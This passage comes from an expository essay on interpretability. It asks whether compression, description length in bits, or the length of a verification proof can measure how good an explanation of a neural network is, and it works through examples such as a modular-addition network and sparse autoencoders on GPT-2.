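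A zip program compresses text without understanding it, which seems to count against any close link between compression and understanding. Queloz and Beckmann reply that even a zip program is sensitive to some structure, such as repeated strings and common symbols. The question is which structure a compression exploits. When the answers in the adding network's table are in order, each row of 113 is the previous row shifted by one place, so a zip program can shrink the list a great deal by copying. If the questions are shuffled first, the repeats disappear and the zip program saves very little space, but a person who knows the rule can still predict every answer.

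The two accounts are closer than they may seem, because Queloz and Beckmann say that understanding is deeper when the model is more compressed, more accurate and more widely applicable. They mainly add the requirement that the compression come from the structure of the subject, not just from the notation. That is the right requirement, but applying it takes some prior knowledge of that structure, which astronomers have for the planets but researchers studying a language model are usually still trying to gain.

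### Why people prefer a few principles

Limited memory explains why people need models they can store and handle, but Queloz and Beckmann don't think it explains why people so admire a few principles that a teacher can pass on in one sitting. They look for the reason in what people use the concept of understanding for. We rely on pilots, doctors and mechanics, but rarely see enough of their work to know how they would cope with an unusual case. Asking them to explain something is quicker than watching them work. Experts therefore need a form of understanding they can demonstrate in conversation, and teachers need one they can pass on to students. Both needs favour a few general principles.

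Systems built only for accurate prediction face neither demand. Queloz and Beckmann expect such systems to reach what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complex for anyone to follow. They think many current neural networks are in this position.

The argument is plausible, but they offer no test of it. A hermit with a poor memory would also want a few general principles, so it is hard to say how much of the preference comes from memory and how much from social life. The adding network is a mixed case. It had nobody to convince or teach, yet it still learned a compact method, apparently because of the penalty on large weights. But the method was not in a form people could read, and researchers had to do a good deal of work to recover it.

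### Scoring what the listener gains

Cope and McBurney (2021), in *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness*, put the listener at the centre. They count as an explanation anything she observes that leaves her understanding the phenomenon better than before. Its effectiveness is her understanding score afterwards minus her score at the start. The understanding score is the product of five quantities:

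- the share of the information in the phenomenon that she possesses, which is the mutual information between her internal state and the phenomenon, divided by the phenomenon's Kolmogorov complexity;
- compression, the Kolmogorov complexity of what she knows about the phenomenon divided by the number of bits she uses to store it;
- integration, which is zero if that knowledge has no bearing on anything else and rises as more of it does;
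- utilisation, her success in tests that require both the phenomenon and her background knowledge, with simpler tests counting for more;
- her own report, which is 1 if she says she understands and 0 if she says she doesn't.

The score lies between 0 and 1, so effectiveness lies between −1 and 1. A negative value means the listener ended up more confused.

Suppose two people know all of the adding network's answers, one from the rule and the other by heart. They have the same information about the answers, but their compression differs. It can be close to 1 for the person who uses the rule, but it is below 0.001 for the person who memorised the answers, because she stores 87,100 bits that a 72-bit program could replace.

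The score doesn't depend on the explanation's length. An hour-long explanation at a blackboard can score better than a one-line formula if the listener leaves with a compact idea she can use. This is a sensible departure from Chaitin, who judges a theory only by its length.

The self-report is harder to defend. Because the five quantities are multiplied together, an expert who is too modest to say that she understands scores zero. If a friend then reassures her without mentioning the subject, her score rises to its full value, so by this measure the reassurance is an excellent explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Henk de Regt has argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Cope and McBurney treat saying that one understands as necessary but not sufficient, since a confident listener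 who has learned nothing still scores zero.

Nobody can calculate the score because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity and AIXI, neither of which can be computed. AIXI is a theoretical agent that always makes the best possible choice, and how well it would do on a test determines whether the test is fair. Cope and McBurney acknowledge that they need substitutes for both Kolmogorov complexity and AIXI. In practice, one would have to test listeners before and after the explanation.

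### A smaller copy of the network

Two common ways of making a network smaller are quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits (for example, 8 instead of 32), and distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Even if the smaller network behaves almost exactly like the original, a person who opens its file still finds only a long list of numbers.

On Chaitin's view, whether a quantised network explains anything depends on what one wants to explain. Quantising the adding network does not help explain its answers, because the weights still take more space than the table of answers. A large language model is different because it has far more possible inputs than weights. Its quantised version is a shorter program that produces nearly the same output, so it is a better theory of that output than the original network.

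The quantised network only nearly matches the original, which could be a problem, because an essay in Inference that sets out the same view requires a theory's output to match the data exactly. A quantised network that answers even one prompt differently would then explain nothing. Adding a list of exceptions solves this, and if the list is short, the smaller network still counts as the better explanation. That result is wrong, because a researcher who can't understand a network with 32 bits per weight won't understand it any better with 8.

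Wilkenfeld avoids this result because he compares people rather than files. He lets scientists use computers, and points out that a scientist whose computer has just frozen still understands her theory. But a person who only knows how to start the program doesn't understand much, and having a smaller network to run doesn't change that.

Queloz and Beckmann would ask what makes the compression possible. Quantisation works when a network tolerates rounding, which is a shallow fact about the network, so this kind of compression is close to shorthand. Distillation is a harder case because the smaller network has to learn for itself and may pick up real regularities in its subject. If it does, then by their definition it could have some opaque understanding of that subject, though not of the larger network. The distilled copy may not even work in the same way as the original, since two networks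 can add by different methods and agree on every answer.

By Cope and McBurney's measure, giving someone the smaller file achieves nothing unless it changes her understanding. But the recipient could be a machine, and one that can take in and use the smaller network might gain a great deal from a file that is useless to a person. Cope and McBurney make the general point that a domain may be interpretable to some agents and not to others.

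A smaller copy may still help researchers because it has fewer parts to study. But they then have to explain the copy itself and check their findings against the original.

### Simple for whom?

If simplicity depends on the listener, explanation may seem to be a matter of taste, which worried Hempel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed out that a poor explanation can satisfy the person who asked, and he was reluctant to tie explanation to understanding. Friedman replied that understanding can have a psychological element without being merely subjective. Knowledge has one too, because it involves belief, and few people think that knowledge is merely subjective.

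The encyclopedia also describes John Greco's distinction between the object of understanding, such as the streets of Manhattan, and its vehicle, such as a map of them. Different people need different maps of the same streets. Similarly, different people need explanations of different lengths for the adding network, even though it computes its answers the same way whoever is asking.

Conditional complexity, K(x|y), captures part of this if x is the explanation and y is what the listener already knows. The account of the circles takes a paragraph for a reader who knows trigonometry, but anyone else also needs part of a school course. K doesn't measure how long it takes to unpack a description, which matters a great deal to people, who can't run the training script in their heads even though it is short.

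Paul Humphreys raised a well-known example from logic in 1993. A single connective, the Sheffer stroke (written ↑ and meaning "not both"), can replace "and", "or", "not" and "if". This makes the basic vocabulary as small as possible, but "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and longer statements soon become unreadable. Wilkenfeld says that most people could only memorise such a system by brute force. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the longer formulas cancel out the benefit of a smaller vocabulary in everyday reasoning, but that for someone studying logic itself, discovering that one connective is enough is a real insight. What counts as simple therefore depends on the task as well as the person.

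How information is arranged can matter more to understanding than how short it is. Morales Carbonell (2023) argues in *Compressing Graphs* that what a person understands has the form of a graph, or network of linked items, and that she can then compress this graph. *Compressing Graphs* also discusses a thought experiment by Georgi Gardiner about two robots with the same information on a topic. One stores it as a list of statements, and the other adds explicit links between them. Gardiner argues that the second robot is in the better state, although the links presumably take up extra space.

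In *Beyond Explanation*, Dellsén says that a person understands a phenomenon when she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of how it depends on other things. The more accurate and comprehensive the model, the better she understands. This definition doesn't require the model to be short. A printout of all the weights is about as accurate and comprehensive as a model of a network can be, so the only obstacle to understanding the network this way is that a person must grasp the printout.

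Wilkenfeld argues that grasping requires some simplicity because understanding is a state of mind, and whatever it consists of has to fit in a mind. If the thing understood is too complicated to fit, the understanding must be simpler than the thing. This rules out the printout for every human reader, but it is no reason to prefer the shorter of two accounts that both fit.

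## How can simplicity be measured in bits?

To choose between two explanations that a person could understand, researchers need a way to measure how simple each one is. Most count parts, such as the dictionary features active on an input or the connections in a circuit, and consider the explanation with fewer parts simpler. Description length also includes the bits needed to specify which parts they are, how strongly each is active and what each consists of. The two measures often agree, but when they don't, counting parts tends to favour explanations that are effectively lookup tables.

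### Counting parts

Researchers usually call a circuit minimal if removing any one of its parts would harm its performance on the task. A minimal circuit isn't always the smallest one, because a different circuit might do the same task with fewer parts. The test result also depends on what the researcher replaces a removed activation with, such as zero, its average value or a random value.

Components that cancel each other out are a further problem. Suppose two components push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both doesn't change the output, so both look unimportant in a test that removes everything outside the circuit at once. But removing either one alone does change the output, so Bushnaq and colleagues would count both as important.

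The number of bits needed to specify a given number of parts also depends on how many there are to choose from. Picking out 100 connections from 10,000 takes about 800 bits. If the researcher divides the network more finely, into a million connections, picking out 100 takes about 1,470 bits. Neither figure includes a description of what the connections do.

The usual measure of simplicity for a sparse autoencoder is L₀, the average number of features active on an input. Making the dictionary larger usually lowers L₀, because one specialised feature can replace several general ones. But each feature then takes more bits to identify.

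Suppose the adding network's activations at some early point are the sum of one part that depends on a and another that depends on b. A dictionary of 226 features, one for each value of a and one for each value of b, describes any input with two active features. Naming one feature out of 226 takes log₂(226), or 7.82, bits, so describing an input takes 15.64 bits. A dictionary with one feature for each of the 12,769 pairs needs only one active feature per input, and naming it takes 13.64 bits.

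The second dictionary is twice as simple as the first by L₀, and naming its active features takes 2 fewer bits per input, even though it just lists all the inputs. The first dictionary comes out simpler only when we also count the bits needed to write down the dictionaries themselves. If writing down one feature takes 1,000 bits, the first dictionary takes 226,000 bits and the second about 12.8 million. Saving 2 bits on each of the 12,769 inputs offsets only about 25,500 bits of that difference.

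### Sparse autoencoders as a code

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes choosing sparse autoencoders by description length instead of sparsity. Description length is the size of the message needed to send a network's activations to someone who must reconstruct them to within an agreed error. The message contains the active features and their strengths for every input, together with the decoder, the part of the autoencoder that turns features back into activations. Among the autoencoders that meet the error limit, the best is the one with the shortest total message, called the MDL-SAE.

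The sender transmits the decoder only once, whereas the list of active features grows with every input. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore leave the decoder out of their calculations, and bound the cost of describing one input by

description length ≲ L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

where D is the number of features in the dictionary and B is the number of bits needed to record the strength of one active feature. A code that gives common features shorter names can do better than this.

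They apply the formula to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The layer they consider has 768 activations at each token (a word or part of a word). An existing autoencoder for that layer has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active per token. They allow 7 bits per number. The table compares using this autoencoder with sending the activations directly and with using two dictionaries so large that one feature per token is enough.

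| What the sender transmits | Numbers sent per token | Dictionary size | Bits per token, excluding the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations themselves | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| Features of the sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| An entry from a table of every possible 128-token text | 1 | a number with 602 digits | 2,006 |
| An entry from a table of one billion observed tokens | 1 | 1 billion | 37 |

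Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993 bits for the third row, which is 7 × 1,999. But their formula adds the 7 bits to the 1,999 bits needed to name the entry, which gives 2,006. The autoencoder still needs fewer bits, though by a much smaller margin. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison slightly favours the autoencoder, because it captures only 93 per cent of the variance in the activations while the other methods lose nothing.

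They don't consider the fourth row, which is more damaging. They argue that minimising description length usually rules out tables of memorised activations, but a table covering a billion observed tokens needs only 37 bits per token, far fewer than the autoencoder. This figure is low because the formula leaves out the dictionary. At 7 bits per number, the autoencoder's dictionary takes about 134 million bits, or 0.13 bits per token when spread over a billion tokens. The table's entries take 5,376 bits per token, because each one is a full set of activations that the friend uses only once. Leaving out the dictionary therefore makes little difference for an ordinary autoencoder, but it omits almost all of the table's description length.

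The main experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity, and compared those that reached the same mean squared error on test images, 0.0150. They then rounded the feature strengths as coarsely as they could without raising the error much, which left about 5 bits per active feature. Finally, they calculated the description length from how often each feature took each value.

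Autoencoders with small dictionaries and many active features learned dots and fragments of digits. Those with large dictionaries and few active features learned shapes close to the whole digits in the training images, and their descriptions were long because each feature took many bits to identify. Autoencoders between these extremes gave the shortest descriptions, and their features looked like pen strokes that could appear in several digits.

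This result is encouraging, but the only evidence that strokes are easier to interpret is pictures of sample features, with no ratings by people. The total also omits the bits needed to describe the dictionary, which matter for a dataset as small as MNIST. A dictionary of 1,000 features, each with a 5-bit number for every one of the 784 pixels, would add about 65 bits per image when spread over the 60,000 training images.

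### When should a feature split?

Larger dictionaries often replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Some splits reveal real distinctions, but others just produce dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the choice with two features, A and B, that are either on or off. One dictionary contains only A and B, and uses both when both are present. The other has three features that never occur together: A without B, B without A, and both. The second dictionary always has a lower L₀, so anyone who only minimises L₀ will always split the features.

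Counting bits can favour either keeping two features, A and B, or splitting them into three: A and B together, A alone, and B alone. Suppose A and B are each present on 10 per cent of inputs and are independent. Coding the two features separately then takes 0.938 bits per input, while coding the three takes 0.954, so keeping two is better. If instead both are present on 8 per cent of inputs, and each appears alone on 2 per cent, the two features still take 0.938 bits but the three take only 0.685, so splitting is better. When A and B are each present on 10 per cent of inputs, splitting takes fewer bits once their correlation exceeds about 0.16.

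The difference arises only because the code treats each feature separately. Both dictionaries distinguish the same four situations, so a code that used the correlation would need the same number of bits for either. Ayonrinde and colleagues require separate coding so that people can understand each feature without knowing which others are active, a property they call independent additivity.

They allow one exception, for features arranged in a tree. Every bird is an animal, so a code can first record whether "animal" is active, and record whether "bird" is active only when "animal" is. This always takes fewer bits than separate features for "bird" and "other animal", although it makes more features active at once.

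Since 2024, other papers have addressed the number of bits needed to describe the dictionary. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares ordinary sparse autoencoders with a method that groups features into small blocks, using activations from DINOv3, an image model. Its bit count includes the active features, the remaining error and the dictionary, whose bits are divided among the tokens it is used to describe. At the error level tested, the blocks gave shorter descriptions than single features at every dictionary size and level of sparsity, and blocks of two to four dimensions were best. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, reduces dictionary storage by allowing each feature only a few nonzero entries in fixed positions. This improves the trade-off between storage and accuracy, but storage is only part of the description length.

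### Short descriptions of the weights

Parameter decomposition applies the same idea to a network's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* defines a network's mechanisms as the set of components that minimises the total description length of its behaviour per data point, over the training data. The method uses an approximation because this length is hard to minimise directly. At first, each component was as large as the whole network, so the method needed a lot of computation. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, used much smaller pieces and tested them by removing them at random, but its developers also worked mainly with toy models.

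The method of Bushnaq and colleagues builds on these two. It splits each weight matrix into subcomponents of the simplest kind, each formed by multiplying two lists of numbers together. An auxiliary network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training lowers the total importance and requires that unimportant subcomponents be removable in any combination. It tests some removals at random and others that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible.

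Here too, counting parts is not enough. A subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs counts once whenever the network uses it for either job, so splitting it in two never lowers the count. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a penalty that rises slightly faster than how often the network uses a subcomponent. They justify this by arguing that a small error in a frequently used subcomponent affects more outputs, so its numbers have to be more precise, and the number of bits they need grows with the logarithm of how often it is used. They also say they found this penalty largely by trial and error.

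The method decomposed about 28 million of the 67 million weights in a four-layer language model, leaving out the tables that convert between tokens and activations. This produced 9,972 subcomponents in use, of which the model needed an average of 205 per token.

The original model had a loss (prediction error) of 2.71. With all the subcomponents present, the loss was 2.72. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents with an importance above zero, it rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. Searching for the combination of removals that does the most damage is a harder test. After 20 steps of this search, the average divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect a good decomposition to survive every possible attack, because even unused parts of a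 network add a little noise that a search can exploit. But they think theirs should be more robust than it is.

The evidence on feature splitting is more favourable. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their method with transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate a layer's computation using a dictionary of features. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. When they varied the number of subcomponents available to their own method from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different definition of "in use"). They saw the same pattern in a smaller language model and several toy models. This suggests that the number of subcomponents in use depends on the network and not on how many are available.

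The decomposition greatly reduces what someone studying one input has to read, but the full set of subcomponents is little or no shorter than the original weights. Naming the 205 of 9,972 subcomponents used for a single token takes at most about 2,720 bits. Each subcomponent contains between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, so those 205 contain between 315,000 and 787,000, or 1 to 3 per cent of the weights that the method decomposes. All 9,972 together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, about as many as the 28 million weights they came from. The decomposition also includes leftover matrices, which are added to the subcomponents to reproduce those weights exactly.

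Bushnaq and colleagues also warn that a short list of the parameters used on an input is not the same as a short description of the computation. For 100 + 50 in the adding network, the list might include the weights that turn each number into sines and cosines and the weights that produce the scores. It wouldn't show how the neurons in between multiply the sines and cosines together, which is the step that makes the method work.

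Their diagrams of the language model have the same gap. They show which subcomponents influence which others and how strongly, but not how each output depends on its inputs, so nobody can calculate the model's answer from a diagram alone. Bushnaq and colleagues say that their explanations of the model's behaviour are incomplete for this reason.

### Compressive refinement

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a general way to compare decompositions. They represent a model as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, where each box stands for a function. The cost of explaining the model then has two parts:

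total cost = representation cost + interpretation cost

The representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and the contents of each box. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to connect those contents to a person's concepts. It depends on the person, while the representation cost depends only on the model and the chosen code.

A refinement replaces boxes with more detailed diagrams that compute the same functions. It is compressive if it doesn't increase the representation cost. Smaller boxes are simpler but need more wiring, so refinement helps only up to a point. Even a compressive refinement can produce boxes that are harder to understand. Under the parsimony criterion, a compressive refinement therefore improves an explanation if and only if the representation cost falls by at least as much as the interpretation cost rises.

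For example, one could treat the adding network as a single box that contains its table of answers, which takes 87,100 bits. Replacing the table with a diagram of the five circles saves most of those bits, but the reader then has to understand sines and cosines. If the trigonometry takes fewer bits than the diagram saves, the circles are the better explanation. They probably are, but nobody has a way to measure in bits what the reader has to understand.

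Mathematically, the criterion only restates that a sum falls when one part falls by more than the other rises. It is still useful because it shows that researchers who report only how compact a decomposition is have left out one of the two parts. Gauderis and colleagues note that most recent progress has been on the representation cost because it is much easier to work on.

Gauderis and colleagues also prove that compression is guaranteed to help under a code in which a shorter description is never harder to interpret. The guarantee follows almost directly from the assumption, because such a code already gives shorter descriptions to decompositions that are easier to understand. They suggest choosing a code that favours properties people expect to be interpretable, such as sparsity or hierarchy. They acknowledge that this assumes people can understand most of the important things a capable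 model does, a belief they call explanatory optimism. If the belief is wrong, a shorter description may not be any clearer.

The preferred explanation also depends on the starting diagram. If the diagram is a single box for the whole network, and the network makes no errors, the rule (a + b) mod 113 is also a compressive refinement, and it is shorter than the circles. To favour the circles, one has to start from a diagram that already separates the network's internal steps and require the refinement to preserve what each step computes. Description length can then help simplify those steps, but it doesn't determine whether they need explaining.

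### Must a simpler explanation be wrong somewhere?

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) argues that any explanation significantly simpler than the model it explains must differ from it on some input. Whether this seriously limits interpretability depends on Rao's definitions.

Rao treats a model f and its explanation g as functions from the same inputs to the same kind of outputs. The theorem states that if the Kolmogorov complexity K(g) is less than K(f) by more than a constant, then f and g differ on at least one input. The proof is that if they agreed on every input, they would be the same function and so have the same shortest program.

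The theorem is correct, but it applies to the function a network computes, not to its weights. If the adding network makes no errors, the rule (a + b) mod 113 matches it on every input and is far shorter than its weights, which doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem also doesn't limit how much shorter a perfect description of a language model's behaviour could be than the model's weights.

Where the theorem does apply, it guarantees only that there is at least one disagreement. If the adding network gets 20 inputs wrong, the bare rule is several hundred bits shorter than the rule with its list of exceptions, and it mispredicts the network's output on 20 of 12,769 inputs. Few people would reject the rule as an explanation because of those 20 errors.

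Rao's definition of an explanation also excludes most of what interpretability researchers look for, because it depends only on inputs and outputs. The circles and the one-line rule give the same answers, so under this definition they are the same function with the same complexity, even though only the circles describe how the network adds.

Rao makes some stronger claims that don't hold up, including that a simpler explanation must have an average error above zero even when the average covers only some of the inputs. The adding network was a counterexample while it was still memorising. The rule (a + b) mod 113 made no errors on the training pairs, and its description was probably far shorter than one of the network's whole function.

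An explanation of a random yes-or-no function can store three quarters of the full table of answers and, for the remaining inputs, give whichever answer is more common among them. It will be wrong on at most an eighth of all inputs. This contradicts Rao's claim that an explanation even slightly shorter than the full table will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of them.

Rao also gives an upper bound for functions whose output can't change faster than some rate L. With d input dimensions and a permitted error of δ, an explanation of roughly (L/δ)^d × log(L/δ) bits is enough. This size grows exponentially with d. The bound comes from dividing the input space into a grid and storing one value per cell. This method doesn't use any structure particular to the function, so a network with many inputs may still have a short explanation.

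### Choosing the code

Every bit count in these methods depends on choices about the code, such as the precision of each number, and these choices affect some comparisons more than others. By the formula for MDL-SAEs, the GPT-2 autoencoder takes fewer bits than the raw activations at any precision above about 1.4 bits per number, so that result depends little on the precision chosen. Precision matters more when comparing this autoencoder with a hypothetical one that has 100,000 features and needs only 60 active ones to reach the same accuracy. At 7 bits per number, the hypothetical autoencoder would take 1,417 bits per token, slightly more than the original's 1,405. At 16 bits per number, it would take 1,957 bits, fewer than the original's 1,990. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore first find the lowest precision that keeps the error acceptable.

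Bushnaq and colleagues face a similar choice when they group subcomponents into larger components. Every time the network uses a component, they count log₂(k) bits for naming it among k components, plus a constant α for each subcomponent inside it. A larger α gives more weight to the size of each component relative to the number of components. With 10,000 components, two equally common ones, each used in half the cases where the other is, should merge if α is below about 6.6 and stay separate above that. Bushnaq and colleagues say they didn't tune α carefully and rarely used the grouping.

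In *Defining and Evaluating the Degrees of Abstraction in Explanations with Kolmogorov Complexity*, Lemeire and Buijsman (2025) defend such measures even though the results depend on the programming language. They propose that a variable in an explanation is at a suitable level of abstraction if breaking it into less abstract variables would increase the Kolmogorov complexity. They argue that this criterion matches people's intuitions and is useful for evaluating explanations of AI systems. Their case is most convincing when the difference in complexity is large, as it is between the rule and the table of answers, and much weaker for a gap of 12 bits between two autoencoders.

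Leaving out the dictionary can make a much larger difference, as the table of a billion tokens shows. Bushnaq and colleagues also leave it out when they group subcomponents, because it only has to be described once and its length becomes negligible over a large enough dataset. That is reasonable if the dictionary stays the same size as the dataset grows. It is also reasonable for a researcher who has already studied the dictionary and only wants to describe one more input, but someone new to the network has to learn the dictionary first.

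A person also needs to know what the entries mean. A computer with the decoder can identify a feature from its number, but a reader can't tell from the number what the feature represents. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the features themselves as the explanation, though they note that, strictly speaking, someone still has to interpret them in ordinary language. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model write labels of about eight words for 10,000 subcomponents. If each word comes from a vocabulary of 50,000, a label takes about 125 bits and the whole set about 1.25 million. That is very little compared with the millions of numbers in the subcomponents. But a complete account has to count the bits in both, because people can't interpret the numbers without labels and nobody can reconstruct a subcomponent from eight words.

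## Can the length of a proof measure an explanation?

If we judge explanations of the adding network by their length in bits, its short training script does well, however much work it leaves to the reader, and the rule (a + b) mod 113 does better than the explanation in terms of circles. Both results change if we instead measure how much work it takes to check a claim about the network.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use mathematical proofs to grade explanations of a network. They aim to prove that the network gets at least some fraction b of its inputs right. To do this, they turn an explanation into a verifier, a program that reads the network's weights and returns a value for b. They also give a general argument that b can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. They then grade the explanation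 by how close b comes to the true accuracy and how many arithmetic steps the verifier needs. The number of steps stands in for the length of the proof, because a full proof would have to write out each step.

Without understanding a network, anyone can prove that it is at least 0 per cent accurate. Anyone can also prove its exact accuracy by running it on every input and counting the right answers, but this proof is as long as it can reasonably be. An explanation is worth something if it gives a better guarantee than the first proof for less work than the second.

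For the adding network, this brute-force proof takes 12,769 runs. A printout of the weights doesn't reduce that number. The rule doesn't either, because it specifies what the answers should be but not whether this network gives them. The circles could reduce it, because they are claims about the weights, and the answers follow from them. So the printout scores nothing when explanations are measured by proof length, and the circles rank above the rule. Description length could not produce this ranking without extra conditions.

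### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues worked with a simpler network than the one that adds. It is a transformer with one layer and a single attention head, which sets how much weight each position in the input gets. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to check every one. The copies' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

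The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to into the answer. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one. The order of the four numbers hardly matters, and neither does a direct path from the last number to the answer that bypasses attention. Copying is unreliable for the seven or so smallest numbers, but that only matters when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01 per cent of inputs.

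The first shortcut relies on attention taking a weighted average. Gross and colleagues prove that the network gets an input such as 50, 12, 31, 7 right if it gets a set of simpler inputs right. These keep 50 as the largest number and 7 as the last, and contain at most one other number from the original, as in 50, 12, 12, 7 or 50, 31, 31, 7. The verifier also assumes that the numbers always come in the worst possible order, which weakens the guarantee only slightly because order hardly matters. This leaves fewer than 64 × 64 × 64 × 4 (about a million) combinations to check. The proof needs about four million times fewer steps than brute force and guarantees 95.3 per cent accuracy.

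To shorten the proof further, the verifier has to avoid looking at three numbers together. For example, it can calculate the worst effect of the direct path once and use that for every possible largest number. But treating the parts separately loses information. If one quantity rises from 0 to 10 as a number grows, and another falls from 10 to 0 so that their sum is always 10, adding their separate minimums gives 0. Someone who knows which parts of the network barely vary can regroup the terms to avoid much of this loss, which doubles the guarantee with roughly the same amount of computation.

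| Proof | Arithmetic steps | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Two at a time, regrouped | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Two at a time, not regrouped | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Two at a time, regrouped, with simplified attention | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

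The guarantees are averages over the 151 networks, and Gross and colleagues round the other figures to the nearest power of two. The last column is their measure of how much understanding a proof uses. It counts the numbers someone would still have to measure to know the network's behaviour if the structure described in the proof is correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 scores to measure for each of the 16.8 million inputs.

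Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. A hundred of the strategies are variants of the proof that takes two numbers at a time, and researchers who already understood the mechanism designed all of them. The simplified treatment of attention halves the unexplained dimensions but makes the proof longer, at least for a network this small. Brute force is also a very easy baseline to beat. The network has 8,320 weights, calculated from the layer sizes that Gross and colleagues give, and these weights already determine everything it does. Most of the shorter proofs leave about that many dimensions unexplained.

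The advantage over brute force is clearer for longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would need about 2¹⁴⁸ steps, roughly a billion trillion times the computation that trained GPT-3. The proof that handles three numbers at a time runs in less than two minutes and guarantees 88.4 per cent accuracy on average.

### Why shorter proofs give weaker guarantees

Across all the strategies, proofs that use more of the mechanism give worse guarantees, because they also simplify more and lose more accuracy. But among proofs of the same kind, a more faithful explanation gives a better guarantee. Several strategies treat the attention scores as a single pattern that depends only on the size of the number. This is more accurate for some of the 151 networks than for others, and the same proof gives tighter guarantees for the networks where it is more accurate. For the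 strategy with the clearest trend, the closeness of the match accounts for 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantees.

Gross and colleagues also describe guarantees as a severe form of ablation. In an ordinary ablation, the researcher chooses what replaces the parts that an explanation leaves out. A proof in effect replaces them with the values that would do the most damage, so a lucky choice of replacement can't be the reason an explanation passes.

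Assuming the worst case becomes a problem when there are many small errors. A network computes its attention scores by multiplying several weight matrices. In the resulting table of scores, the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next, so ignoring the rest adds little error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would take less computation, but the verifier would then have to assume that the separate errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee useless.

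The gap between the typical total and the worst case grows with the number of errors. A hundred unrelated errors, each either +1 or −1, typically add up to about ±10, but a proof that uses no information about their signs has to allow for 100. With ten thousand errors, the typical total is about ±100, and the proof has to allow for 10,000.

Gross and colleagues regard difficulties with proofs as difficulties in understanding networks. But they also suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why errors don't build up from one layer to the next. If they are right, a weak guarantee needn't mean that anyone has overlooked part of the mechanism. The errors may stay small because they are unrelated, and there may be nothing more to understand.

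### Adding up rectangles

Attention-only networks lack the kind of layer that is hardest to summarise. Nanda and colleagues described the inputs and outputs of the adding network's middle layer, but not how its neurons compute one from the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, studied this layer in networks that add modulo 59 and use the "pizza" method. Earlier researchers had confirmed what the layer does by trying every input, which counts as no understanding when understanding is measured by proof length.

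Yip and colleagues wanted a check whose number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of weights plus the number of inputs. A check can hardly do better, because it has to read each weight at least once. Running the layer on every input uses each weight once per input. With 3,481 inputs and a 512 × 128 weight matrix, that takes about 228 million steps, compared with about 69,000 for the check they wanted, ignoring constant factors.

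In the pizza method, the network averages the points for a and b on each circle. The average lies at the angle w(a + b)/2 or directly opposite, where w = 2πk/59 and k is the circle's frequency, so the middle layer has to double the angle. Each neuron on that circle has its own angle φ and computes cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), or the negative of this if the average lies on the opposite side. It outputs zero if the result is negative. It then adds to the score of each candidate answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ).

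The neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up their contributions is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and its weights set the width. The exact area is

∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is highest when c is the right answer, just as in the clock method. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b, which is the same for every neuron, this is the score the network needs.

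The explanation makes possible a check that takes little compute, because the slope of the curve never exceeds 2, whatever a, b and c are. The widths of the rectangles therefore limit how far the network's total can be from the true area. A single calculation from the weights gives a limit on the error that holds for every input.

Yip and colleagues obtained error limits of between 0.48 and 0.70 for the main network's four frequencies, relative to the average size of the area. A limit of 1 would be no better than assuming that the layer contributes nothing. They also tried every input and found that the actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05, so the limits are over ten times too high for most frequencies. Yip and colleagues attribute this to an incomplete understanding of the integration. The errors from neighbouring rectangles that are too wide and too narrow partly cancel out, but they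 don't know how to calculate this with little computation.

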